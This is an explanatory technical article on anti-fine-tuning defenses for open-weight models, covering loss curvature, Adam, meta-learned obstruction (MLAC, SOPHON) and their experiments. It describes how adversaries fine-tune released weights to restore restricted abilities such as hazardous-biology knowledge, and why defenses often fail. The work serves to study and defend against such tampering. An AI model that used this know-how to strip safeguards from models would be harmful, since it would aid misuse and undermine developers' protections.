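# How Anti-Fine-Tuning Training Obstructs Gradient Descent

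## What fine-tuning does, and what can slow it

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on a new dataset. It uses a fairly small set of examples to adjust the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the model computes, until the model does a new job. It costs little because someone else has already paid for the original training. A hospital can use it to turn a general language model into a summarizer of discharge notes, and a person can also use it to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse. Once the developer has published the weights, nobody can stop the training run, which can be very short. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, went from 48% to above 60% on a multiple-choice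 exam in hazardous biology within 10 to 93 training steps.

Anti-fine-tuning training changes the weights beforehand so that this kind of fine-tuning run works poorly. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) called this aim task blocking, and later papers call it immunization or tamper resistance. The defender alters the weights before release, and the adversary then fine-tunes them toward the restricted task, which the defender wants to block. The retained tasks are the ordinary abilities that the defender wants to keep.

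The defender loses control of the weights once they are released. Rosati and colleagues state the goal as a single intervention before release that maximizes the number of steps an adversary needs to learn the restricted task, without degrading the model's original performance. Henderson and colleagues measure how much data and computation the adversary needs, and compare both with what training from random weights would take. By their standard, a block has fully worked when the released weights give the adversary no advantage over random ones. No such method can stop an adversary who has enough data and computation to train from scratch. Some defenders also want honest users to be able to fine-tune the model for other purposes, which is harder than only preserving its original performance.

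These demands can coexist because two models with the same outputs can respond differently to training. For example, multiplying one weight by 100 and dividing the next weight along the same path by 100 leaves the outputs the same but greatly changes the gradients that training follows.

### One update

Training needs a single number for how wrong the model is, called the loss. Language models almost always use cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token (a word or a piece of one), averaged over the text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives 0.

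The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone went up slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇L(θₖ)

Here θₖ is all the weights after k steps, and η is the learning rate, which scales each update. Rosati and colleagues tried rates between 0.000001 and 0.00003 on Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning repeats this update many times, each time on a few new examples.

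The gradient describes the slope only at the current weights, and the slope changes as the weights move. The Hessian, H, records how: it is the matrix of second derivatives, with one entry for every pair of weights. A large curvature along some direction means that the slope there changes quickly. Writing g for the gradient, the loss after one small step is approximately

L(θ) − η‖g‖² + ½η² gᵀHg

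The middle term is the decrease in loss from following the gradient, and the last term is the effect of curvature. Where the surface curves upward along the step, the last term offsets some of that decrease, and because it grows with the square of η, a large enough learning rate makes the loss rise. The Hessian of a language model with billions of weights is too large to write out, so researchers compute its product with a chosen vector, which takes about as much computation as two gradients.

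### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and the loss ½(λ₁u² + λ₂v²), where λ₁ > λ₂ > 0. The loss is lowest at u = v = 0. The gradient is (λ₁u, λ₂v), and the Hessian is diagonal with entries λ₁ and λ₂. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies u by (1 − ηλ₁) and v by (1 − ηλ₂).

If η is larger than 2/λ₁, the multiplier for u falls below −1. Each step then moves the weight across zero to a point farther away than where it was before. The steepest direction therefore limits the learning rate for all the others. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with curvatures of 20 and 1, for which the limit is 0.1. The run converges at a rate of 0.09 and diverges at 0.11, even though v still shrinks toward zero.

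The cap on the learning rate slows progress most in the flattest direction. At η = 1/λ₁, u reaches zero in one step, while each step multiplies v by 1 − 1/κ, where κ = λ₁/λ₂ is the condition number. Making v a hundred times smaller takes 44 steps when κ is 10 and about 4,603 when κ is 1,000; for large κ, the count is about 4.6κ. A larger rate, 2/(λ₁ + λ₂), roughly halves both figures, to 23 and 2,303. Momentum, which adds part of the previous move to the current one, can at best make the count grow in proportion to √κ instead of κ.

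A large κ does not guarantee slow fine-tuning. If the example starts at u = v = 1 with λ₁ = 1,000 and λ₂ = 1, the loss is 500.5, and a single step at a learning rate of 1/λ₁ cuts it to 0.5. The condition number is 1,000 and v has barely moved, but 99.9% of the loss is gone because nearly all of it lay in the steep direction. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) calls a large κ necessary for slow convergence but not sufficient. The factor 1 − 1/κ comes from an upper bound on the remaining distance to the solution, and a run can be fast even when that bound falls slowly. The paper's proof also assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction everywhere, which is not true of a neural network's loss.

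### Adam and real networks

People almost always fine-tune language models with Adam or a close variant rather than plain gradient descent. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides that weight's step by the square root of the average. On its first step, it therefore moves every weight by almost the same distance, whatever the size of its gradient. In the example above, v would move about as far as u, despite the thousandfold difference in curvature.

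How much this helps depends on whether the steep and flat directions line up with single weights. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (Podorozhny, 2026) compares the two-weight loss with a copy rotated by 45 degrees. In the original, each direction corresponds to one weight, so rescaling each weight by its own curvature reduces κ to exactly 1. In the rotated copy, each direction mixes both weights equally, so rescaling them separately leaves κ unchanged. On networks that fit images, Podorozhny found that rescaling reduced κ by a factor of 16 to 887, but on the problems where Adam stalled, κ was still 100,000 to 1,000,000 after rescaling.

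*Towards Quantifying the Preconditioning Effect of Adam* (Das, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) supports this with an earlier theoretical result. For a quadratic loss in d dimensions with an unrotated Hessian, the number of steps Adam needs without momentum grows with d or κ, whichever is smaller, while the number gradient descent needs grows with κ. In two dimensions, this saves many steps when κ is large, but for a model with eight billion weights, the guarantee improves on gradient descent only if κ exceeds eight billion. Das and colleagues also found that Adam can do worse than gradient descent when the Hessian is strongly rotated. None of this was measured on language models, so a step count derived for plain gradient descent is only a rough guide to how many steps an adversary using Adam will need, and probably an overestimate.

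The threshold at 2/λ₁ is also less strict for neural networks. Textbook theory guarantees that the loss falls at every step while η stays below 2 divided by the largest curvature, which *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) and most of this literature call the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues trained image classifiers and found that the sharpness rises during ordinary training until it reaches 2/η, then hovers there. In one run at η = 0.01, the weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction once the sharpness passed 200. The loss spiked some 215 steps later, then fell unevenly for the rest of the run. That work is five years old and used plain gradient descent on the full dataset, but *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) still describes large-scale training as often crossing the limit without becoming unstable. A defender who raises the sharpness slightly above what the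 adversary's learning rate allows should therefore expect to disrupt training only temporarily. To make the run fail, the excess has to be large, or there has to be no flatter region nearby for the weights to move into.

### Three ways to obstruct descent

One way to slow fine-tuning is to make the loss curve so sharply that a step of normal size overshoots the minimum and increases the loss, which forces the adversary to take tiny steps. Rosati and colleagues designed a method called SpecDef to do this by enlarging the singular values (the stretching factors) of a few weight matrices. Raising all curvatures together has no effect in exact arithmetic, because if the loss becomes a thousand times steeper everywhere, the adversary can divide the learning rate by a thousand and follow the same path. The defender must therefore either make some directions much steeper than others or force the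 learning rate so low that the updates are lost to the hardware's limited precision. Rosati and colleagues try to force the learning rate that low, and note that many language models already fail to learn at rates below 0.000001.

A plateau slows fine-tuning because the loss there is high but its gradient is close to zero. With learning rate η and gradient g, each step of gradient descent lowers the loss by about η‖g‖², so a gradient ten times smaller makes progress a hundred times slower. A plateau protects less against Adam, which divides out the overall scale of the gradient and so keeps its steps at roughly their usual length. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a step of fixed length ρ along the gradient lowers the loss by about ρ‖g‖, so a gradient ten times smaller makes progress only ten times slower. The width of the plateau also matters with Adam, because steps of normal length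 will eventually reach its edge.

Cross-entropy does not naturally produce plateaus. When the model gives the correct token almost no probability, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's raw score is close to −1, nearly its largest possible magnitude. The gradient on the weights can then vanish only if the layers below pass back almost none of that signal. Plateaus are also related to curvature: in the two-weight example, the slope along v is λ₂v, so a very small λ₂ makes that direction nearly level and also makes κ large. Nguyen and colleagues ask for both a large κ and small gradients because their lower bound on the loss remaining after a given number of steps rises as κ grows and as the gradients shrink.

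Even when the gradient is nonzero and the steps are of normal size, gradient descent can also damage an ability the adversary wants to keep, such as writing fluent English. Suppose g is the gradient of the restricted-task loss and h is the gradient of the loss on that other ability. A step of −ηg changes the second loss by about −η(g·h). If g and h point in opposing directions, every step that teaches the restricted task damages the other ability.

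A well-trained model sits near the bottom of its ordinary loss, where h is almost zero, so this first-order damage also nearly vanishes at the moment of release. The curvature term remains, now with the Hessian of the ordinary loss in it. The defender therefore has to make the ordinary loss rise steeply in exactly the direction that the restricted task moves the weights, or make the two gradients conflict once the weights have moved. If this works, the adversary's model loses its general ability, which is called collapse. Whether collapse counts as a success for the defender depends on the threat. It fits the goal of Rosati and colleagues, since a wrecked model is of little use to an adversary, but a hospital that triggers it by accident will not consider it a success.

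### Smoothness, distance and bad local minima

Two quantities recur in classical bounds on how many steps descent needs. One is the smoothness constant L, the fastest rate at which the gradient can change per unit of distance travelled, which is at least as large as the largest curvature anywhere. The other is D, the distance from the starting weights to the solution. With a learning rate of 1/L, gradient descent finds a point where the gradient is smaller than ε within (L·D)²/ε² steps. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), Nesterov's accelerated method, a refined form of momentum, brings the loss to within ε of its minimum in about √(2L·D²/ε) steps. A hundredfold increase in L multiplies the first bound by 10,000 and the second by 10.

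Both figures are numbers of steps that suffice in the worst case, so a particular run may finish sooner. A defender who raises L removes the adversary's guarantee of a quick run, but the run may still be quick.

Fine-tuning takes little compute because pretrained weights already lie close to good weights for a great many tasks. Increasing that distance for a restricted task has turned out to be a poor way to slow fine-tuning, though it looks promising. According to Rosati and colleagues, methods that push the weights away by running gradient descent backward on the restricted task have proved ineffective.

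The most intuitive remaining plan is to place the model at a local minimum of the restricted-task loss, well above the global minimum, so that gradient descent gets stuck there. Henderson and colleagues illustrated their method roughly this way, with the released weights at a poor local optimum or saddle point for the restricted task and on an open slope for the desired one. Such poor local minima are rare in large networks. At a local minimum, the loss must not decrease in any direction, and a model with eight billion weights has eight billion independent directions. If the loss decreases in even one direction, the point is a saddle, which gradient descent can usually escape.

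The formal support for this intuition is old and rests on simplified models. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) used results from the physics of disordered magnets to show that the number of local minima with much higher loss than the best ones falls exponentially as the network grows, under assumptions that include independent variables. *Local minima in training of neural networks* (2016) calls the broader idea the "no bad local minima" hypothesis and traces it to a 1989 proof for networks with a single linear middle layer. Both papers concern the minima that ordinary training is likely to reach. A defender searches for bad minima deliberately, and may find them even if they are rare.

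Rosati and colleagues answer that the search is computationally intractable. One of the results they cite comes from *How to trap a gradient flow* (Bubeck and Mikulincer, 2020), which shows that in very high dimension, finding a point where the gradient is smaller than ε takes on the order of 1/ε² gradient evaluations in the worst case. That result concerns level points of any kind, good or bad, so it supports their claim only indirectly. Their other objection seems stronger. Training with added random noise can move the weights out of a hollow, so even a defender who found one could not rely on it.

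### Simulated training

Several defenses create these obstructions with meta-learning, which here means training on the result of simulated training. They follow a procedure called MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* and which *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) still uses in the same form. An inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the current weights θ for one or a few steps. One step gives θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ), where α is the inner learning rate. An outer loop measures the loss at θ′ on new data and uses it to adjust the starting weights θ. Finn and colleagues wanted models that are easy to fine-tune, so their outer loop lowers the loss after fine-tuning. A defender can raise it instead, while adding a second term to preserve performance on the retained tasks. Computing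 the exact outer gradient requires differentiating through the inner step, which gives (I − αH)∇L(θ′) and takes extra computation because it involves the Hessian H. The first-order approximation leaves out αH and applies the gradient at θ′ directly to θ. On the two-weight loss, the exact outer gradient along u is λ₁(1 − αλ₁)²u and the approximate one is λ₁(1 − αλ₁)u. These have opposite signs when λ₁ exceeds 1/α, so the approximation is least reliable in the very steep directions that a curvature-based defense tries to create.

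## Self-destructing models and meta-learned adversarial censoring

Meta-learned adversarial censoring, or MLAC, applied this reversal of MAML to language models. Henderson and colleagues posted it in 2022 and published it in 2023, along with two exact measures of task blocking. The experiments are old and very small, but later defenses kept the two nested loops and have several of the same difficulties.

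### Measuring a block

Suppose an adversary has n labelled examples of the restricted task. They can try many fine-tuning recipes, with different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of steps, and keep whichever works best. Henderson and colleagues write F for the set of recipes, and its size stands roughly for the adversary's budget. Their first measure compares the best result from the released weights θ with the best result from random weights θʳ:

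E_data(θ, n) = max M(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max M(f(θʳ, Dₙ))

Both maxima are over the recipes f in F. Dₙ is the set of n examples, f(θ, Dₙ) is the model that recipe f produces from them, and M is accuracy or another score where higher is better. If the best recipe reaches 80% from the released weights and 65% from random ones, the few-shot improvement is 15 points. The defender averages this difference over several values of n and wants the average to be zero or less. Pushing the average far below zero gains the defender little, because the adversary can always discard the released weights and start from random ones.

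The second measure fixes the performance level p and compares costs:

E_compute(θ, p) = C(F, θʳ, p) − C(F, θ, p)

C is the computation the adversary needs to reach p. It can be measured in arithmetic operations, training steps, hyperparameter trials or hours. If reaching p takes 10,000 steps from random weights and 500 from the released weights, the adversary saves 9,500 steps by starting from the released weights.

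The right measure depends on how much data the adversary has. With plentiful data, a randomly initialized network may learn the restricted task too, so the few-shot improvement is close to zero even for an undefended model, and the released weights help the adversary only by saving computation. Henderson and colleagues, who introduced task blocking, measured only the few-shot improvement and left the saving in computation to future work, so their paper doesn't report how much longer the adversary has to train.

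### Censoring without simulated fine-tuning

MLAC extends an older technique from fairness research. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) trained an encoder, a network that turns each input into a list of numbers called a representation. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict a sensitive attribute such as gender from that representation. Training alternates between updating the adversary's weights to improve its predictions and updating the encoder's weights to make those predictions worse. An encoder could prevent any adversary from predicting the attribute by outputting the same numbers for every input, so the loss also rewards the encoder for keeping the information needed to reconstruct the input or to predict something useful.

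Edwards and Storkey report that the encoder gets weak gradients when the adversary is too competent and uninformative gradients when the adversary is too incompetent.

Their adversary never changes the encoder's weights, which is reasonable when one organization produces the representations and another only receives them. But someone who has downloaded the whole model can retrain the encoder to pass on the censored clues again, because they are still in the raw text. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns that censoring against a weak adversary may not hold against a strong one. By the same reasoning, a defense that has to survive fine-tuning should train against an adversary that fine-tunes.

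### One round of MLAC

Henderson and colleagues divide the model into a feature extractor, which holds most of the weights θ, and two small output layers called heads. One head performs the retained task, and the other, which belongs to the simulated adversary, performs the restricted task.

1. The defender samples a fine-tuning recipe from a pool that stands in for F, such as K steps of Adam, and draws fresh batches of data for both tasks.
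2. The inner loop starts from the current θ and the adversary's head, and trains copies of both on the restricted task for K steps. It keeps every intermediate version of the weights, θ₁ to θ_K.
3. The defender computes the restricted-task loss of each version on a separate batch, giving ℓ₁ to ℓ_K, and the retained-task loss ℓ_d of the original θ.
4. The outer loop updates the original weights with learning rate η: θ ← θ − η∇[ℓ_d − (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_K)/K].
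5. The adversary's head and its inner learning rate move in the direction that lowers the average restricted-task loss, and the retained-task head trains on ℓ_d.

The minus sign in step 4 reverses MAML. Without the retained-task term, the outer loop could satisfy its objective by making the whole network useless. Step 5 keeps the simulated adversary competent. If the adversary's head or learning rate stayed fixed, the defender might find weights that work only against that one poor choice.

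Averaging the loss over all K versions rewards the defender for obstruction at every stage of the run, but it also lets one very large early loss outweigh low losses later. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) observed roughly this in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* when they used negated cross-entropy as the outer loss on a larger model.

The restricted task in the experiment has only two labels, so a model can have a high loss and still retain the relevant information. If the fine-tuned model always gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99, its loss is 4.6, far above the 0.69 of a coin flip, yet the adversary can get an almost perfect classifier by swapping the labels. MLAC calibrates the predictions before scoring them to prevent this. At each inner step, it solves a small convex optimization problem to find the linear transformation W of the raw scores that makes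 the correct labels most likely, with every entry of W between −1 and 1. A negative W swaps the labels back, so the defender gains nothing from a model that merely flips them, because its loss after calibration is low.

Calibration also limits how high the defender can push the loss. Setting W to zero makes both labels equally likely, so the loss under the best W can never exceed 0.69 on that batch. Without calibration, negated cross-entropy has no such limit, and Tamirisa and colleagues had to impose one when their version of MLAC for large language models diverged.

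### Differentiating through the inner loop

Step 4 requires the gradient of the loss at the fine-tuned weights with respect to the starting weights. For a single inner step of gradient descent, the fine-tuned weights are θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ). Now shift the starting weights by a small amount δ. By the definition of the Hessian, the gradient at the starting weights changes by Hδ, so the fine-tuned weights shift by

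δ − αHδ = (I − αH)δ

where I is the identity matrix. The outer loss changes by the dot product of ∇L(θ′) with this shift. Because H is symmetric, the factor can move to the other side of the product, which gives the exact outer gradient stated earlier, also called the meta-gradient:

(I − αH)∇L(θ′)

H comes from the starting weights and the inner-loop batch, while ∇L(θ′) comes from the fine-tuned weights and the separate batch. With K inner steps, the chain rule adds one factor per step, and the exact meta-gradient becomes

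(I − αH₀)(I − αH₁)…(I − αH_{K−1})∇L(θ_K)

where Hᵢ is the Hessian after i steps. The first-order approximation replaces every factor with I. In effect, it assumes that shifting the starting weights by δ shifts the fine-tuned weights by exactly δ.

A single weight x with loss ½cx², where c is the curvature, shows when this assumption fails. The gradient at x = 1 is c, so one inner step from there with α = 0.5 moves the weight to x′ = 1 − 0.5c. The first-order gradient is then cx′, while the exact gradient is cx′(1 − 0.5c).

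| Curvature c | x after the inner step | Exact meta-gradient | First-order gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.75 | −1.5 |

At c = 1, the first-order gradient has the correct sign but is twice as large as the exact gradient. At c = 3, the inner step overshoots the minimum, and the first-order gradient has the wrong sign. If the defender starts at x = 1 with an outer learning rate of 0.1, one ascent step along the exact gradient moves x to 1.075 and raises the loss after fine-tuning from 0.375 to 0.433. A step along the first-order gradient instead moves x to 0.85 and lowers that loss to 0.271, which helps the adversary.

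This can happen even when the simulated run converges. At c = 3, the inner step cuts the loss from 1.5 to 0.375, and the run diverges only when c is above 4. Averaging over more steps, as MLAC does, does not fix the sign. Over 16 inner steps at c = 3, the exact gradient averages 0.0625 and the first-order gradient averages −0.0625.

Many researchers accept the approximation anyway because the exact calculation takes a lot of compute and memory. It requires a backward pass (the computation that produces a gradient) over another backward pass, which *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) discusses as a limitation of its own method. *ForeSplat* (2026), which applies meta-learning to 3D scene reconstruction, notes that the inner loop's memory use grows in proportion to K for the exact gradient but stays constant for the first-order one. It adds that differentiating through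 the full run accumulates ill-conditioned gradients.

The first-order version has also performed well in ordinary meta-learning. On a standard image test where the model sees one example of each of five classes, Finn and colleagues got 48.07% accuracy with the first-order version and 48.70% with the exact one. With five examples per class, the scores were 63.15% and 63.11%. Dropping the second derivatives sped up the network computation by about a third. They attributed the similar accuracy partly to networks of this type being almost linear over short distances, which keeps H, and therefore the error, close to zero. This explanation doesn't apply when a defender raises the curvature, because H is then no longer close to zero.

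*Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) also gives reason for caution. It proves that first-order updates can settle at points where the true meta-gradient is not zero. The remainder is proportional to the inner learning rate, and running the outer loop for longer does not remove it. The paper therefore accepts the approximation only when the inner learning rate is small.

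For small inner steps, it is also possible to see what the missing terms would have contributed. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, expanded both gradients in powers of the learning rate for plain gradient descent. Averaged over random batches, they are approximately

exact: ḡ − 2Kα·d

first-order: ḡ − Kα·d

Here ḡ is the average gradient of the loss at the starting weights. The vector d points in the direction that increases the dot product between gradients from different batches of the same task. When that dot product is large and positive, a step on one batch also improves performance on the others.

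A defender ascends these gradients instead of descending them. The ḡ term only raises the model's restricted-task loss before fine-tuning. The d term obstructs fine-tuning by making gradients from different restricted-task batches agree less, so that each step helps less with examples it did not use. The first-order approximation keeps half of this effect, and with K = 0 it disappears. The expansion is reliable only while αK is small, so it is more useful for explaining what each term does than for predicting the size of the effect in a long inner loop.

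### The experiment

Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a language model with about 4 million weights, compared with 8 billion in Llama-3.1-8B. They used a collection of online biographies that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues had used in *Bias in Bios* (2019) to study gender bias in occupation classification. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019) reports that the collection contains 397,340 biographies with 28 occupations and a binary gender label. The retained task was to identify the person's profession, and the restricted task was to identify their gender.

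The original biographies made the task too easy. A randomly initialized network learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from only 10 examples, so pretraining could add at most a few points, leaving almost no benefit to block. Henderson and colleagues therefore replaced all the pronouns with "they" and "their". The text still contains some gender information, since De-Arteaga and colleagues found that other features can act as proxies once the explicit indicators are gone.

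MLAC ran for 50,000 meta-training steps. To test the resulting weights, the researchers gave each adversary a small dataset and 50 fine-tuning trials, with an automated search over the learning rate, the batch size, the maximum number of steps and which layers to freeze. They repeated the search 6 times with different random seeds and data subsets. Only the fine-tuning data was scarce. The search could use the entire evaluation set to pick the best hyperparameters, which favored the adversary.

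At every dataset size, adversaries did about as well from the MLAC weights as from random ones, so by the first measure the block was nearly complete. Adversarial censoring, which is MLAC with K = 0 and no calibration, had no apparent effect. With K = 0, MLAC simulates no fine-tuning, and the outer loop raises the restricted-task loss only at the current weights. Edwards and Storkey designed adversarial censoring against an adversary that only reads the representation, but the adversaries in this test could also retrain the encoder. Its failure here supports the argument that the simulated adversary must be able to change the encoder too.

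The length of the inner loop made the largest difference. Henderson and colleagues tried K = 0, 4 and 16, and found that, on the model they tested, 16 simulated steps were enough to bring the adversary close to random performance, even though real fine-tuning could run for up to 1,000 steps. Calibration helped less, improving results only modestly on average across the three values of K. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), which trains image models to keep a protective behavior after fine-tuning, also found that a long simulated attack tracked the direction of later attack updates better than a short one.

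When the researchers fine-tuned the MLAC weights for the retained task, identifying professions, few-shot accuracy was higher than with ordinary BERT-tiny. However, MLAC had already trained on professions throughout its 50,000 steps, which the researchers acknowledge makes the comparison unfair to BERT-tiny. The result shows that one set of weights can block one task and still support another. It gives little evidence about whether a hospital could fine-tune the same model for a third task the defender had not anticipated, and Henderson and colleagues leave that question open.

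### What the result does not settle

Henderson and colleagues suggest, only as an intuition, that the weights are stuck at a poor local optimum or saddle point. The experiment measured accuracy after fine-tuning but not gradient sizes or curvature, so it cannot confirm what the loss surface looks like.

A simpler explanation, which fits the results at least as well, is that MLAC may have removed the features of BERT-tiny that help to identify gender. The adversary would then have to learn them from a handful of examples, as a random network must. Weights stuck at a bad optimum might well do worse than random ones, but the MLAC weights did about the same. This is weak evidence, because a random network trained on so few examples already does poorly, leaving little room to do worse. Counting the steps needed to reach a fixed accuracy, or tracking the gradient during fine-tuning, would help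 to distinguish the two explanations.

If MLAC only removes the head start from pretraining, it should stop protecting the model once the adversary has enough data to train a randomly initialized network on the task. Identifying gender in short biographies may not require much data. Losing the head start would be a serious obstacle for a capability that a language model acquires only through very expensive pretraining, but MLAC would then have to remove that head start from a far larger model without destroying the other capabilities that depend on the same features.

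The 2023 experiment tested meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) on one small model and one pair of classification tasks, with a large labelled dataset for the task to be blocked, so it does not show that the method works more broadly. Henderson and colleagues list larger models, related datasets that the defender did not train on, and stronger adversaries as future work, including adversaries who fine-tune small added modules instead of the full weights. Results at larger scale have been discouraging so far. Even after Tamirisa and colleagues capped the loss, their version of MLAC for Llama-3-8B preserved too little general ability and resisted fine-tuning unevenly. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing such defenses, re-implements seven of them but not MLAC.

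## SOPHON and non-fine-tunable learning

*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) applied MLAC's nested loops, previously used on a small text classifier, to image models. The method, also called SOPHON, alternates simulated fine-tuning with ordinary training and uses outer losses that level off as the model gets worse. The experiments are now dated, and the largest classifier has 53.9 million weights, but they cover many more fine-tuning settings than MLAC, which used a single pair of tasks.

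### Two goals

Deng and colleagues call a model non-fine-tunable for a restricted task if fine-tuning it there costs about as much as training a new model from scratch, or more. The defender also wants intactness, meaning that the protected model f_θ does about as well as the original model f₀ on the original task:

E_S[L(f_θ)] ≈ E_S[L(f₀)]

E_S is the average over data from the original task. On the restricted task, with average E_A, the protected model's loss should stay far above the original model's after the same fine-tuning procedure φ:

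E_A[L(φ(f_θ))] ≫ E_A[L(φ(f₀))]

Earlier work on non-transferable learning only asked for poor performance on the restricted task at release, before any fine-tuning.

The verbal definition is stricter than the second formula. A protected model can end up far worse than the fine-tuned original and still beat a model trained from scratch. Deng and colleagues count that outcome as a partial success for the adversary, and it occurs in their results.

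Combining the two goals gives the objective that the defender minimizes:

−E_A,φ[L(φ(f_θ))] + μ·E_S[L(f_θ)]

The first term averages over many fine-tuning procedures, and μ sets the weight of the original task. Deng and colleagues first expressed intactness as a hard limit on how much the original-task loss could rise, but switched to this weighted sum because the constrained problem is very difficult to solve.

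### The training loop

1. The defender samples fine-tuning settings: a learning rate between 0.000001 and 0.01, a batch size between 50 and 250, and a choice between keeping the model's final layer and resetting it to random values.
2. For each setting, the defender copies the current weights θ and trains the copy on the restricted task for K = 50 steps of Adam.
3. After every step, the defender computes a suppression loss on a separate batch of restricted-task data, then takes a weighted sum over all steps and settings.
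4. One Adam step, with a learning rate of 0.0003, moves the original θ to reduce that sum.
5. One ordinary training step on original-task data, with a learning rate of 0.0005, repairs some of the damage.

The defender repeats this 800 times. Deng and colleagues used three GPUs and sampled one setting per GPU in each round.

This loop only approximates the objective. It uses fifty steps in place of a run to convergence. It also omits the weight μ because it takes separate steps for the two terms, so their balance depends on the number and size of the steps the defender takes for each. Finally, it uses the first-order approximation, which can have the wrong sign where the curvature is high. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation may make the algorithm less accurate. Because it omits the Hessian terms, which describe curvature directly, any obstruction that SOPHON creates arises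 without them.

### Losses that level off

The obvious suppression loss is negated cross-entropy, but its gradient is largest when the model is already very wrong. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the raw score of class i is ŷᵢ − yᵢ, where ŷᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For the correct class, the derivative is ŷᵢ − 1, which approaches −1 as ŷᵢ approaches zero. A defender who maximizes cross-entropy therefore still pushes that class's score down with almost the largest possible gradient when the model is very wrong, and the loss has no upper limit. Deng and colleagues show five such runs that failed, some with abrupt jumps and divergence, others with losses that stopped being valid numbers.

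Their first replacement is inverse cross-entropy, which the defender minimizes:

L_ICE = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ yᵢⱼ ln(1 − ŷᵢⱼ)

Here i runs over the N examples and j over the classes. For one example, the loss is −ln(1 − p). Its derivative is p with respect to the correct class's score and −ŷⱼp/(1 − p) with respect to the score of each other class j, so all of these derivatives approach zero as p does.

The second replacement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from being equal across all C classes:

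L_KLU = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/C) ln(C·ŷᵢⱼ)

The derivative on the score of class j is ŷⱼ − 1/C. With ten classes, the gradient on the correct class's score has these sizes:

| Probability of correct class | Cross-entropy | Inverse cross-entropy | Divergence from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

In the bottom row, the uniform loss instead raises the correct class's probability back toward 0.1. This loss requires no labels, so it suppresses every classification task on the restricted images. Inverse cross-entropy requires labels, so it suppresses only the labelled task. Deng and colleagues argue that it could suppress classifying race from faces while leaving, say, gender classification intact.

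*Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) describes both losses as fitting a fixed wrong target instead of maximizing an error, and says that losses of this type always converge better. It summarizes inverse cross-entropy as ordinary cross-entropy with the label changed from y to 1 − y, which matches the formula above only when there are two classes. With more classes, the flipped label would also reward spreading the probability evenly over the wrong answers, which inverse cross-entropy does not do.

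Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have the same problem. They learn to predict the noise ε that someone has added to an image, and the usual loss is the squared error of the prediction ε̂. Its derivative on each predicted value is 2(ε̂ − ε), which grows without limit as the prediction gets worse. Deng and colleagues replace it with a "denial of service" loss:

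L_DoS = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ, tᵢ)‖²

Here f(xᵢ, tᵢ) is the noise ε̂ that the model predicts for noisy image xᵢ at diffusion step tᵢ. The derivative of the denial-of-service loss with respect to ε̂ is 2ε̂, which is zero when the model predicts no noise. Suppose the true noise value is 1 and the model predicts −9. The squared-error gradient then has size 20, and a defender who maximizes that error pushes the prediction even farther from 1. Minimizing the denial-of-service loss instead moves the prediction toward 0, where it stops.

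Deng and colleagues ran more than 200 optimizations with the two classification losses and saw no instability. However, the small gradients at the end are those of the defender's loss. The adversary trains with ordinary cross-entropy, so a suppression loss that levels off does not by itself make the adversary's loss flat.

### Tests on a classifier

In the main test, Deng and colleagues used CAFormer, an image classifier they had pretrained on ImageNette, a set of ten easy object classes. The restricted task was CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles. The defender and the adversary each got half of the CIFAR-10 training images. SOPHON lowered accuracy on ImageNette from 99.6% to 96.2%.

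The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 passes over the data, or epochs, which come to 5,000 updates.

| Starting weights | All weights | New final layer only | New final layer, then all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.8% | 44.5% | 85.1% |
| Non-transferable learning | 84.4% | 56.2% | 86.7% |
| SOPHON | 15.2% | 10.4% | 13.3% |

Training from scratch reached 62.7% accuracy, and guessing gives 10%. Non-transferable learning had also reduced accuracy to about 10% at release, but fine-tuning all weights with a new final layer raised it to 38.1% after one epoch and 78.5% after five. A high restricted-task loss at release therefore gives little protection later, as MLAC's failure when it simulated no fine-tuning also showed.

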